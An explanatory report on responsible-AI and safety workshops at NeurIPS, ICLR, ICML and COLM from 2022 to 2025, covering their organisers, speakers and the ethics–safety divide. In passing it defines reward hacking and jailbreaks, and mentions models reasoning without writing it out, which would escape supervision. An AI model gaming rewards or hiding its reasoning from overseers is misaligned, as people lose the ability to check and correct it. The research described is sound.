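# Workshops on responsible and sociotechnical language-model research at machine learning conferences, 2022–2025

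## Who were the two research groups, and what is a conference workshop?

Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) is a series of one-day workshops on the risks and harms of language models, the programs that generate text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. It met in 2023 and 2024 at NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, and in 2025 at COLM, the newer Conference on Language Modeling. The organisers wanted the second meeting to highlight new research directions and get separate communities talking, according to NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024). The first pair they named was "the AI safety and FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency, and ethics) communities".

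FATE research, also called AI ethics research, deals mostly with harms from systems already in use. AI safety research aims to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control. The largest part of it covered here is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems, including systems more capable than today's, pursue what people intend. The two groups seldom worked together. A workshop could bring them together for a day, and the rules of workshops did much to determine what could result.

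### How a workshop works

NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) all set aside time for workshops. Each workshop has its own organisers, speakers and call for papers, and teams of organisers compete for the rooms.

*Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2023* (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure for the first SoLaR. Teams submitted up to three pages on their plans and two on their members by 31 May, and heard back on 5 July. Successful teams then had until 27 October, seven weeks before the meeting, to accept or reject papers. The criteria for proposals included the topic, the speakers, the time for discussion and the team's diversity in viewpoint as well as gender, race and seniority. The chairs wrote that good workshops had helped to "explicitly contrast competing frameworks".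 COLM's *Call for Workshops* (2025) likewise lists building new communities first among its purposes. So a team that promised to bring two estranged fields together was offering what the chairs had asked for. SoLaR's 2024 description still refers to the workshop "proposed herein", which suggests that the organisers wrote it to get the workshop accepted. It is good evidence of what they intended, but not of whether the dialogue happened.

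Conferences reject most workshop proposals. In 2024, NeurIPS received 204 proposals for 56 places and could not accept all the strong ones on large language models (Salim, Han and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*, 2024). ICLR accepted 20 of 103 that year, as many as the rooms in Vienna allowed (Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues, *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024*, 2024). The number of proposals has grown since. ICML (2026) chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals, up from about 150 proposals the year before, and NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 from 454.

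Once a conference accepts a team's workshop proposal, the team issues a call for papers, and the requirements for authors are light. SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2024) set a limit of five pages. At least two reviewers read each paper without knowing who had written it. Authors submitted to one of two tracks. The technical track was for experiments, algorithms and mathematics. The sociotechnical track, which had its own reviewers, was for philosophy, law, policy and qualitative studies. "Sociotechnical" work studies an AI system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it. As a rough guide, the organisers told authors that anything suitable for FAccT or AIES, the two main AI ethics conferences, would suit the sociotechnical track.

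At a workshop, invited speakers give talks, a panel debates, and authors explain their work at posters. SoLaR (2024) had five invited talks and a panel of three. Workshop papers are usually non-archival, meaning they don't appear in formal proceedings and their authors may still publish them elsewhere. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) states this for all NeurIPS workshops.

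That makes a workshop an easy place to mix fields. The conference supplies a room, basic microphones, poster boards and, under the NeurIPS (2026) terms, five registrations. Organisers find the money for anything more, including speakers' travel, which NeurIPS (2024) declined to fund. An author need only write five pages and attend for a day. SoLaR also welcomed non-scientific papers that had already appeared in archival venues outside machine learning, so a legal scholar could take part without writing anything new.

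Workshops are also a weak way to bring the two research groups together. Researchers don't need a co-author from the other field to be accepted, and a paper outside the proceedings is little reward for learning another discipline's methods. Lin and colleagues told applicants that earlier editions of a workshop would neither help nor hinder a proposal, so its organizers start again each spring. People can also attend the same workshop without working together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for venues where groups follow parallel tracks and talk past one another. SoLaR's separate reviewer pool meant that philosophers weren't judged by people who read only experiments, but also that no engineer had to read a philosopher's paper before the poster session. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the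 Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, prefer mixed review panels and venues that require technical and social scientists to write together.

### What each group studies, where it publishes and who pays

FATE research grew out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. As Roytburg and Miller describe it, fairness researchers look for bias in data and models, accountability researchers study who is responsible for a harm in law and within institutions, and transparency researchers try to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect. Typical subjects are facial recognition and automated decisions that people cannot appeal. The field has had two peer-reviewed conferences of its own, FAccT and AIES, since 2018.

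Alignment research grew out of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on machines that become more intelligent than humans and escape their control. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this worry into an engineering agenda. Its five problems were harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted), supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check, safe exploration, and reliability in conditions unlike those of training. Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference solely for their field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to assemble its literature partly from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because much of the newest work comes out as preprints and blog posts. A NeurIPS workshop was therefore a more natural venue for alignment researchers than for ethics researchers, who had another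 place to present their work.

According to Roytburg and Miller, when looking at the same faulty system, safety researchers tend to see a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers see a product of institutions that perpetuate old inequalities. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields work on explaining models' behaviour, on unreliable benchmarks and on learning what people value.

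The sources contain more complaints about funding than figures. Roytburg and Miller say separate funding streams help sustain the divide, and they describe safety research as heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do most good. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) report that ethics researchers say the safety side is better organised and draws away resources, while some alignment researchers deny that the imbalance exists. Bristow and colleagues also warn that the picture of two camps is a caricature, since many researchers fit neither. The labels are misleading too, because reserving "safety" for human extinction implies that biased policing software is not dangerous.

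### The distraction charge

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute also asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" (text reproduced in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). The letter's citations included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models.

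Within days, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) objected that the letter dealt with none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. It described talk of a coming utopia or apocalypse as a dangerous distraction. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors, said that the letter's priorities served the supporters of the institute that published it. The article named the Musk Foundation as a major donor to the institute. In June the editors of *Nature* took the same position, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes their plea to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday".

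The basic charge is that talent, money and attention are finite, so whatever goes to preventing an improbable catastrophe does not go to helping people whom deployed systems are hurting now.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) tests the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The argument's first step is that such talk has four effects: it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns corporate messaging towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist. The second is that these effects draw effort away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both steps. They argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that executives have dominated policy in other industries without talk of doom. Against the claim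 about politicians, they cite California, whose governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They concede that some distraction is possible, since cleaning bias out of training data may look urgent on one view of the risks and useless on the other. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute. The California example covers legislation in only one state, while the complaint extends to research money.

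*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some saw five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout on capability and likelihood. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest study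 did not reproduce it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that ordinary readers can worry about only one thing at a time. But Gebru and colleagues were complaining about what regulators and the industry choose to work on, and five headlines cannot settle that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also acknowledges that the finding leaves open how institutions set agendas, distribute funding and direct regulatory attention.

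### The charge that ethics gives engineers nothing to build

Roytburg and Miller call the less well-known complaint in the other direction the Scoping Argument. It holds that criticism of whole social systems yields recommendations that nobody can write into a training procedure. An engineer who hears that a model should be "just" or "inclusive" still does not know what to change.

Ethics researchers have produced plenty that a company can use, so this description is wrong for the field as a whole. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point to methods for detecting bias, datasheets (which record where a dataset came from and what it contains), and model cards (which report what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people). Two of the pause letter's sharpest critics led work on these tools, Gebru on datasheets and Mitchell on model cards.

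A second reply is that some remedies belong to legislators. Gebru and colleagues asked for rules that would force companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, which is quite specific, though engineers cannot enact it. A target can also be measurable without being meaningful. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17, and many of the technical researchers themselves criticised the habit of reducing harm to a single score. The charge still has some force when applied to the term "justice", because people who disagree about what justice requires will not agree on a test for it.

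A disagreement about facts underlies both complaints. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to how likely each side thinks uncontrollable AI is. In their account, alignment researchers generally expect it to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Anyone who holds the second view will see money spent on the problem as wasted.

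### After ChatGPT

These arguments predate ChatGPT, but its release at the end of 2022 made them far more prominent. Until then, much ethics research had concerned facial recognition and automated decisions about individuals, while much safety research had concerned agents that learn by trial and error. After the release, both groups were studying the same few language models and arguing about them in the newspapers. On 30 May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Workshop proposals for that year's NeurIPS were due the next day.

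NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023) described that December's meeting as an interdisciplinary gathering. A year later, Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, and Mitchell, who had helped write the reply, sat on the same SoLaR panel. The 2024 NeurIPS programme also included workshops on alignment with people who hold differing values, on measuring the broader impacts of generative AI, and on the gap between machine learning research and regulation. SoLaR moved to Montreal for its third meeting (SoLaR, 2025).

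| Workshop | Conference | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR), first | NeurIPS 2023 | 16 December 2023 |
| SoLaR, second | NeurIPS 2024 | 14 December 2024 |
| Pluralistic Alignment | NeurIPS 2024 | 14 or 15 December 2024 |
| Evaluating Evaluations | NeurIPS 2024 | 14 or 15 December 2024 |
| Regulatable ML | NeurIPS 2024 | 14 or 15 December 2024 |
| SoLaR, third | COLM 2025 | 10 October 2025 |

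## What did responsible machine learning workshops cover in 2022?

Before SoLaR, three workshops had "socially responsible" in their titles, all covering machine learning in general, including image recognition, loan decisions and self-driving cars. Socially Responsible Machine Learning (SRML) met at ICML in July 2021 and at ICLR in April 2022. Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning (TSRML) met at NeurIPS on 9 December 2022. Its call for papers set a deadline of 5 October, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so ChatGPT did not influence the submissions.

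ICML's *Workshop on Socially Responsible Machine Learning* lists three harms that worried the organisers of the first SRML workshop: models can discriminate against disadvantaged groups, attackers can deceive models or extract private data from them, and models make predictions that nobody can easily justify. It describes the workshop as a way to connect these problems, which most researchers studied separately. ICLR's *Socially Responsible Machine Learning* repeats the list and adds a passage on foundation models, which are large models such as BERT and GPT-3 that developers train on huge amounts of data and then use for many tasks.

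### The organisers and their fields

Chaowei Xiao, Bo Li and Anima Anandkumar helped organise all three workshops, and Huan Zhang joined them for the two in 2022. The teams had ten members at ICML, twelve at ICLR and six at NeurIPS. Five of the six NeurIPS organisers had worked on the ICLR workshop eight months earlier, and the sixth, Linyi Li, was a newcomer.

Most of the recurring members worked on security and robustness. A model is robust in this sense if small or malicious changes to its input don't make it fail. Li, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, developed a way to certify an image classifier, which means proving that its answer will stay the same when someone transforms the picture within set limits. The team, which included both Linyi Li and Bo Li, presented the work at a computer security conference. Xiao's papers at the first SRML included one on defending systems that recognise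 3D shapes and one on adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that mislead a vision system. Huan Zhang and Bo Li wrote together about whether "safe" reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error within limits, stays safe when someone tampers with what the agent observes.

The SRML teams also included people with other interests. Xueru Zhang helped organise both SRML meetings but wasn't on the TSRML team. For the second meeting, she co-wrote a paper on incentives that lead people to improve their qualifications instead of gaming an algorithm, and on how those incentives affect fairness between groups.

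### Was TSRML a first attempt?

*Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning* was a NeurIPS workshop that its organisers called "the first attempt towards bridging the gap" between the security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory and machine learning communities. That claim is hard to reconcile with their earlier workshops. Seventeen months before, their ICML workshop had invited people from "machine learning, fairness & ethics, security, privacy, etc.", and their ICLR workshop had used the same words.

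Game theory was the only new item on the list, though the programme had already included it. The 2021 workshop had accepted two papers on people who change their behaviour to suit an algorithm, and Xueru Zhang's paper modelled the same problem as a game between the algorithm's designer and the people it evaluates. The organisers also seem to have regarded TSRML as a continuation, since their statement on the team's diversity mentions junior researchers "who have not organized this workshop series" (TSRML, 2022). Perhaps they only meant that it was the first such workshop at NeurIPS.

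The organizers made a better case for the workshop by comparing it with others on adversarial robustness. They wrote that those workshops also covered attacks on models but had no central theme of social responsibility.

The list of communities does not include alignment researchers. The description comes closest to their subject in a sentence about preparing researchers to reduce "the risks of unintended behaviors of sophisticated ML models". It doesn't cover what goals a system might pursue, or how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves.

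### What the papers were about

The SRML workshops accepted 25 papers in 2021, according to ICML's *Accepted Paper* (2021), and 28 in 2022, according to ICLR (2022). The table groups them by subject, alongside the posters from the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety, which NeurIPS hosted on the same day as TSRML. Papers were classified from their titles, and for SRML 2022 from their abstracts as well. Some papers count in two rows and others in none. The larger figures for the safety workshop are approximate because many titles are ambiguous.

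| Subject | SRML 2021 | SRML 2022 | ML Safety 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 25 | 28 | 133 |
| Fairness, social bias and related harms | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Attacks and robustness | 3 | 8 | about 50 |
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | about 6 |
| Language models | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Alignment | 0 | 0 | about 20 |

Fairness was more prominent at SRML than one would expect from the organisers' own research. It was the largest subject in the table in 2021 and came close to robustness in 2022.

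In most of the fairness papers, researchers define fairness as a formula over groups recorded in the data and then look for an algorithm that satisfies it. One of the two best papers in 2022 was about federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Shengyuan Hu, Steven Wu and Virginia Smith defined a model as fair if its average error on each protected group stayed below a set limit, and gave an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee of meeting that limit.

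Yiqiao Liao and Parinaz Naghizadeh studied what happens when training records are biased because earlier decision-makers wrongly rejected qualified people from one group. They showed that a model that satisfies demographic parity (equal selection rates across groups) on the biased records also satisfies it in reality, but a model that satisfies equalized odds (equal error rates across groups) on those records can still violate it in reality.

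That work is useful and counters the complaint that ethics research gives engineers nothing to build, but it covers only part of FATE research. Accountability hardly appears in the 2022 list. The closest papers are two on algorithmic recourse, which identifies what a person refused a loan could change to get one. Neither concerns who should be held responsible for a wrong refusal. None of the 28 papers is a study of law, labour or institutions.

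A few papers did combine fields as the organisers had hoped. Mina Samizadeh and Mohammad Mahdi Khalili studied whether the random noise that protects applicants' privacy could also make a selection process fair. At TSRML, Canyu Chen and colleagues addressed a conflict between fairness and privacy. Most methods for making a classifier fair need each person's sensitive attributes, such as race, but privacy law often means that only deliberately blurred versions are available, as Wimmer, Soria and Chau explain in *When Fairness Meets Privacy*, their slides on the paper. Chen and colleagues used a small number of accurate records to correct for the blurring.

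TSRML's papers also ranged from robustness to social bias. In *Certified Training*, Mueller (2022) presented a way to train models whose resistance to attack can be proved. The method computes bounds for only a small, well-chosen part of the inputs that an attacker could produce, which makes its estimate of the worst case more accurate. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates Is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) examined a standard test for bias in language models, in which researchers fill a gap in a sentence with words for different social groups and compare the model's responses. When Seshadri and colleagues reworded the sentences by hand without changing their meaning, the measured bias fell by as much as 81 per cent or rose by as much as 162 per cent across four tasks.

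Papers on language models were rare at SRML, with only two in 2022. One was about misleading text that still fools a model after being translated into another language and back, and the other was about identifying the words that most influenced a model's answer. None of the 28 abstracts mentions GPT-3, although the organisers had named it in their description. Researchers who worked on language had their own workshop, TrustNLP. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) reviews six years of that workshop, and the 2022 papers it lists include work on bias measures for language models and on whether explanations can help make them fairer. The review sorts papers into six themes, with one for "Machine Ethics & Safety" but no separate one for alignment.

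None of the 53 papers at the two SRML workshops is about alignment either. The closest is a 2022 paper on training a controller together with a mathematical proof that the system it controls will remain stable.

### The Machine Learning Safety Workshop

Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini organised NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* around four topics. The workshop defined robustness as reliability under attack and in highly unusual situations, and monitoring as detecting misuse and unexpected abilities. Alignment meant building models that "represent and safely optimize difficult-to-specify human values". Systemic safety meant using machine learning to address wider risks, for example by defending against cyberattacks or improving officials' decisions.

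*NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022) announced the workshop on the Effective Altruism Forum. To the organisers' knowledge, this was the first workshop at a leading machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with the existing arguments about it. ML Safety Newsletter described the second half as covering catastrophic risks too.

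Fairness does not appear in the announcement or the list of topics. A paper on bias could compete for a best-paper prize, but there was no separate prize money for explaining how a paper related to discrimination.

Organisers at both this workshop and TSRML wanted to make models easier to understand, but for different reasons. TSRML's organisers were concerned about opaque models in fields such as healthcare, education and law. The safety organisers classed interpretability as part of monitoring, because it might reveal the goals and thought processes of advanced AI systems. The same technique could serve both purposes, so one paper might have suited either workshop with a different introduction.

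The safety workshop did accept some research on social harm, although its organizers hadn't asked for it. Only about six of its 133 posters had titles on bias, unequal performance between groups or related harms, including one on face identification and another on biases in large language models. Two of these posters, with overlapping authors including Shalaleh Rismani and Joshua Kroll, came closest to combining the fields by applying safety engineering to the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The title of one began "From plane crashes to algorithmic harm". None of the six invited talks had a title about fairness.

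Several people took part in both the safety workshop and the "socially responsible" series. Song had helped organise both SRML workshops. Bo Li, one of TSRML's organisers, gave an invited talk at the safety workshop. Dorsa Sadigh, who works on robots that learn from people, spoke there and also sat on TSRML's panel, according to NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022). Three of TSRML's six organisers, Huan Zhang, Bo Li and Zico Kolter, co-wrote posters at the safety workshop, all on robustness.

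Robustness was therefore the topic the two programmes shared. It suited both because a patch that blinds a car's camera is dangerous now, and a model that fails under pressure may be more dangerous later. But researchers can work on robustness for years without discussing discrimination or loss of control. Most of the people who moved between the workshops specialised in attacks and defences, so their presence is weak evidence that ethics and alignment researchers were talking to each other.

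NeurIPS scheduled the safety workshop from 9:00 to 16:00 and TSRML from 8:45 to 18:15 on the same Friday. A third workshop, Cultures of AI and AI for Culture, overlapped with both, running from 11:00 to 17:30. Its organisers included the sociologist Alex Hanna, and its panels covered how AI and culture shape each other, a subject close to the social-science side of FATE research. Anyone interested in all three had to choose between them or watch recordings later.

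### A call that named both groups

Of these workshops at ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, SRML and TSRML invited fairness researchers and the safety workshop invited alignment researchers. None of their calls named both groups.

SafeAI (2022), a two-day online meeting that began in February, aimed to consider short-term and long-term safety "jointly with the ethical and legal issues". The people named in its opening slides included an engineer from the defence company Lockheed Martin and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" a year later. In the slides, the organisers asked participants to temper their criticism, because with so many perspectives at the meeting, any paper could be attacked for leaving something out.

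RAIDE (2022), a workshop on responsible AI and data ethics, included both fairness and AI safety in its call for submissions. The call listed fairness and bias as a topic in applied AI ethics, and separately listed robustness and reliability, followed by "AI Alignment, AI Safety" in brackets. Authors could submit on either subject without addressing the other.

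## Who organised SoLaR, and whom did it invite?

SoLaR's organisers asked for work on both fairness and safety in the same call for papers. Twelve people organised the first meeting, at NeurIPS on 16 December 2023. Several were alignment researchers, and only Su Lin Blodgett worked in a FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) group. Six of the twelve organised the second meeting, on 14 December 2024, with six new organisers.

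| 2023 only | Both years | 2024 only |
|---|---|---|
| Su Lin Blodgett | Usman Anwar | Yejin Choi |
| Samuel Bowman | Alan Chan | Liwei Jiang |
| Kawin Ethayarajh | Xin Chen | Valentina Pyatkin |
| Jakob Foerster | Yawen Duan | Maarten Sap |
| Roberta Raileanu | Robert Kirk | Abulhair Saparov |
| Laura Ruis | David Krueger | Kayo Yin |

### The teams

Most of the six people who organised SoLaR in both years had links to David Krueger or to Cambridge, where Krueger was an assistant professor at the time of the first meeting. Krueger supervised the doctorate of Usman Anwar, the first-named organiser in both years. According to MATS's *Alan Chan*, Krueger also co-advised Chan's doctorate at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Yawen Duan, who works on technical AI governance, has a master's degree from Cambridge, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Yawen Duan*. Robert Kirk, a doctoral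 student at University College London, wrote a paper with Anwar and Krueger on reward models, which predict how people would rate a language model's answers. Anwar reports that using several reward models together makes a language model less likely to learn to exploit their mistakes during training.

Krueger's main concern was that AI might wipe out humanity. In Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, Krueger describes the primary goal of the work as increasing "AI existential safety". Krueger also initiated the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that researchers and executives signed in May 2023. On the same page, Krueger calls the problem a "global coordination challenge" and doubts that technical research will be decisive, which is a good reason to want lawyers and policy researchers at a workshop. This view may also help explain why Krueger invited ethics researchers, who had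 spent the spring of 2023 calling talk of extinction a distraction.

Anwar had a similar background. The Future of Life Institute's profile page, *Usman Anwar*, lists Anwar among the institute's 2022 fellows and describes research into why "human-aligned AI systems" are hard to develop. Anwar also held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. The first-named organiser of SoLaR therefore had support from the institute whose pause letter Gebru and colleagues had attacked in March 2023. The fellowships supported Anwar's doctorate and don't show who paid for the workshop, but a sceptical ethics researcher could easily have noticed them.

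Chan came closest to working in both fields. Bennett School's *Alan Chan* gives Chan's focus as "sociotechnical aspects of AI safety", and Machine Learning Street Talk's *#94* mentions projects on value alignment, regulating explainability and measuring harms from language models. By the autumn of 2024, shortly before the second SoLaR, Chan had moved towards policy but remained within AI safety, as a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI while finishing the doctorate. Filan (2024) interviewed Chan for *38.1* at an alignment workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area about the infrastructure that AI agents might need, such as IDs.

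Blodgett, who had real standing in the ethics field, was the team's clearest link to it. AIhub's *The Good Robot podcast featuring Su Lin Blodgett* (2023) introduces Blodgett as a senior researcher in the FATE group at Microsoft Research Montréal and summarises an interview that covers, among other topics, why nobody can fully "de-bias" AI. In the year of the first SoLaR, Blodgett co-wrote papers on a dataset for evaluating fairness-related harms in generated text and on measuring bias by prompting a model, and gave a keynote at a workshop on algorithmic injustice in Amsterdam. Blodgett later became a general chair of FAccT 2026.

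The other organisers in 2023 mostly came from machine learning. Samuel Bowman, of New York University and the AI company Anthropic, worked on language models and alignment. Jakob Foerster at Oxford and Roberta Raileanu at Meta specialised in reinforcement learning. Laura Ruis at University College London, Kawin Ethayarajh at Stanford and Xin Chen at ETH Zurich were doctoral students.

In 2024 the organising team shifted towards natural language processing. All six newcomers worked in that field, and four of them (Choi, Jiang, Pyatkin and Sap) co-authored a paper on content moderation at that year's workshop, according to the programme published by NeurIPS. The organisers had therefore added a second group of collaborators. Choi had been an invited speaker at the workshop the year before.

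This made the team stronger on some ethics questions. Sap, for instance, had done fairness research, showing in 2019 that hate-speech detectors were more likely to flag posts written in African American English as offensive. But Blodgett had left, and nobody on the new team had a post in a FATE group, so SoLaR had fewer direct ties to the people who run FAccT and AIES. The change doesn't mean that FATE researchers had lost interest in NeurIPS, since Blodgett had two short papers at Evaluating Evaluations, another workshop at the same conference.

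Computer scientists organised SoLaR. Neither team included a legal scholar or a philosopher, though the organisers invited papers from people in both fields.

### The speakers

The organisers had more freedom to balance their choice of speakers. The table describes each invited speaker's subject in plain words, based on the title of the talk.

| Meeting | Speaker | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Diyi Yang | Language models and culture |
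| 2023 | Deborah Raji | Evaluating real-world harms |
| 2023 | Anton Korinek | Economic disruption and alignment |
| 2023 | Yejin Choi | Privacy and pluralistic values |
| 2023 | Andy Zou | Universal jailbreaks |
| 2023 | Owain Evans | Whether models can reason without writing out steps |
| 2024 | Been Kim | Interpretability |
| 2024 | Zico Kolter | Robustness |
| 2024 | Rida Qadri | Designing AI for a culturally varied world |
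| 2024 | Peter Henderson | Machine learning and law |
| 2024 | Hannah Rose Kirk | Two randomised trials on AI's social impacts |
| 2025 | Yulia Tsvetkov | AI agents in health care |
| 2025 | David Duvenaud | Power-seeking by institutions after human-level AI |
| 2025 | Golnoosh Farnadi | – |

The first programme had the widest range. Raji, who studies how outsiders can audit AI systems, belongs to the accountability part of FATE research. Zou spoke about jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Evans's question matters to alignment researchers because anyone supervising a model by reading its written reasoning would miss any reasoning it did without writing it down. Korinek, an economist, fits neither camp, and Yang and Choi would be hard to assign to one. This supports Bristow and colleagues' point that the two-camp picture leaves out many researchers.

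Yang's invitation may have been partly due to Blodgett, as the two were already running a workshop series that connects language processing with human-computer interaction. If so, this shows why the make-up of an organising team matters, because people tend to invite those they know.

The schedule mixed the subjects too. According to NeurIPS, the six invited talks took forty minutes each, and there were no parallel sessions. Late in the afternoon, after Choi's talk, Zou spoke on jailbreaks. Some authors then gave five-minute talks, including one on teaching AI assistants a group's unspoken norms and another on detecting subtle misogyny, and Evans spoke last. Anyone who stayed in the room to hear both Zou and Evans would therefore have heard these short talks as well. The ninety-minute poster session gave people a better chance to engage with unfamiliar work than listening to talks did, because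 they could question authors directly. In 2024 the organisers extended it to two hours.

Both NeurIPS meetings had an hour-long panel. NeurIPS's *Panel on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research* (2023) lists Sara Hooker as moderator and David Bau, Roger Grosse, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Stella Biderman as panellists. Bau works on interpretability and Grosse on alignment. Prabhakaran, a Google researcher, works on the ethics of language technology. Biderman leads research at EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open language models. In 2024 Foerster, who was no longer an organiser, moderated a panel of Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell and the AI researcher Jeff Clune.

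Judging by the titles, alignment was less prominent in the invited talks of 2024 than in those of 2023. The organisers had advertised speakers on "governance, ethics, fairness, safety and alignment". Henderson's title in SoLaR (2024) contains the word "Aligning", but it refers to aligning machine learning and law. Kolter, who had helped organise TSRML in 2022, spoke on robustness, the subject that workshops focused on fairness and those focused on safety already had in common that year. The organisers left the argument about much more capable systems to the panel, where Bengio and Mitchell could debate it.

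The third meeting was at COLM in Montreal on 10 October 2025, with only three invited speakers, who covered a wide range of topics. Farnadi works on algorithmic fairness. Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, had led a team at Anthropic that tests models' alignment, according to MATS's *David Duvenaud*, and now works mainly on keeping states and institutions aligned with human interests once AI surpasses people. The title of Tsvetkov's talk included both "safety" and "ethics".

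Limited money might explain the shorter list. COLM offered workshops no funding, only a limited number of free registrations that organisers could use for themselves, attendees or speakers. Farnadi works in Montreal and Duvenaud in Toronto, so neither had far to travel. The organisers had also looked for money outside the conference in 2024, when their website had a section for sponsors. A lack of time does not explain the shorter list, because COLM gave each workshop seven to nine hours.

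### The calls for papers

For the first meeting, the organisers emphasised technical work but wrote that they "also encourage" submissions from philosophy, law and policy. In 2024 they gave those disciplines their own track. SoLaR's call that year listed nine general topics without separating them by the two research groups. Bias and exclusion came second, the development and deployment of models third, alignment fourth and auditing fifth. The third topic included crowdwork, the piecework of the many people who label data for AI companies.

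The organisers also listed 51 different papers as examples of what they had in mind. The list includes "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" and the papers that introduced datasheets and model cards, so the organisers were citing work by the pause letter's best-known critics. It also includes "The Grey Hoodie Project", which compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. About eight of the titles concern alignment. One of these papers defines reward hacking mathematically, and another describes how Anthropic trained an assistant on people's judgements of its answers.

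Eleven of the 51 papers had appeared at FAccT (including under its earlier name) or AIES. That is a substantial share for a machine learning workshop, but not every paper published at an ethics conference is ethics research in the narrow sense. For example, one of the eleven is about whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, a standard safety concern.

Some of the examples were by people connected with SoLaR, a circle that by then extended into both fields. Blodgett was the lead author of "Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon", a study of flaws in tests for bias, and Krueger was a co-author of the paper on reward hacking. Zou and Kolter wrote the paper on attacks that work against many chatbots, and Qadri led one on how image generators depict South Asia.

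The reading list was optional, however, so researchers could submit a paper on reward hacking without having read "Stochastic Parrots". The organisers made one slightly more demanding request, encouraging everyone to include a "Social Impacts Statement" on the ethical side of the work and its possible consequences for society. An alignment researcher who took this seriously would have had to think about some of the questions that FATE researchers ask, but the statement was optional and could be written without consulting any FATE researchers.

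The required format was also a practical obstacle for outsiders. Authors had to use LaTeX templates from machine learning conferences, which a legal scholar may never have used before. Engineers can reuse the file for their next submission. The organisers did provide a ready-made template online.

For the 2025 meeting, the organisers reused most of the 2024 call, including its repeated entries and misnumbered references. The main change was on the workshop's home page, where they divided all the topics between an "ML track" and a "socio-technical track". The nine general topics, including bias and crowdwork, went to the ML track. The socio-technical track kept its four topics from 2024: the economic effects of language models, risk assessment, regulation, and the philosophy of alignment and safety.

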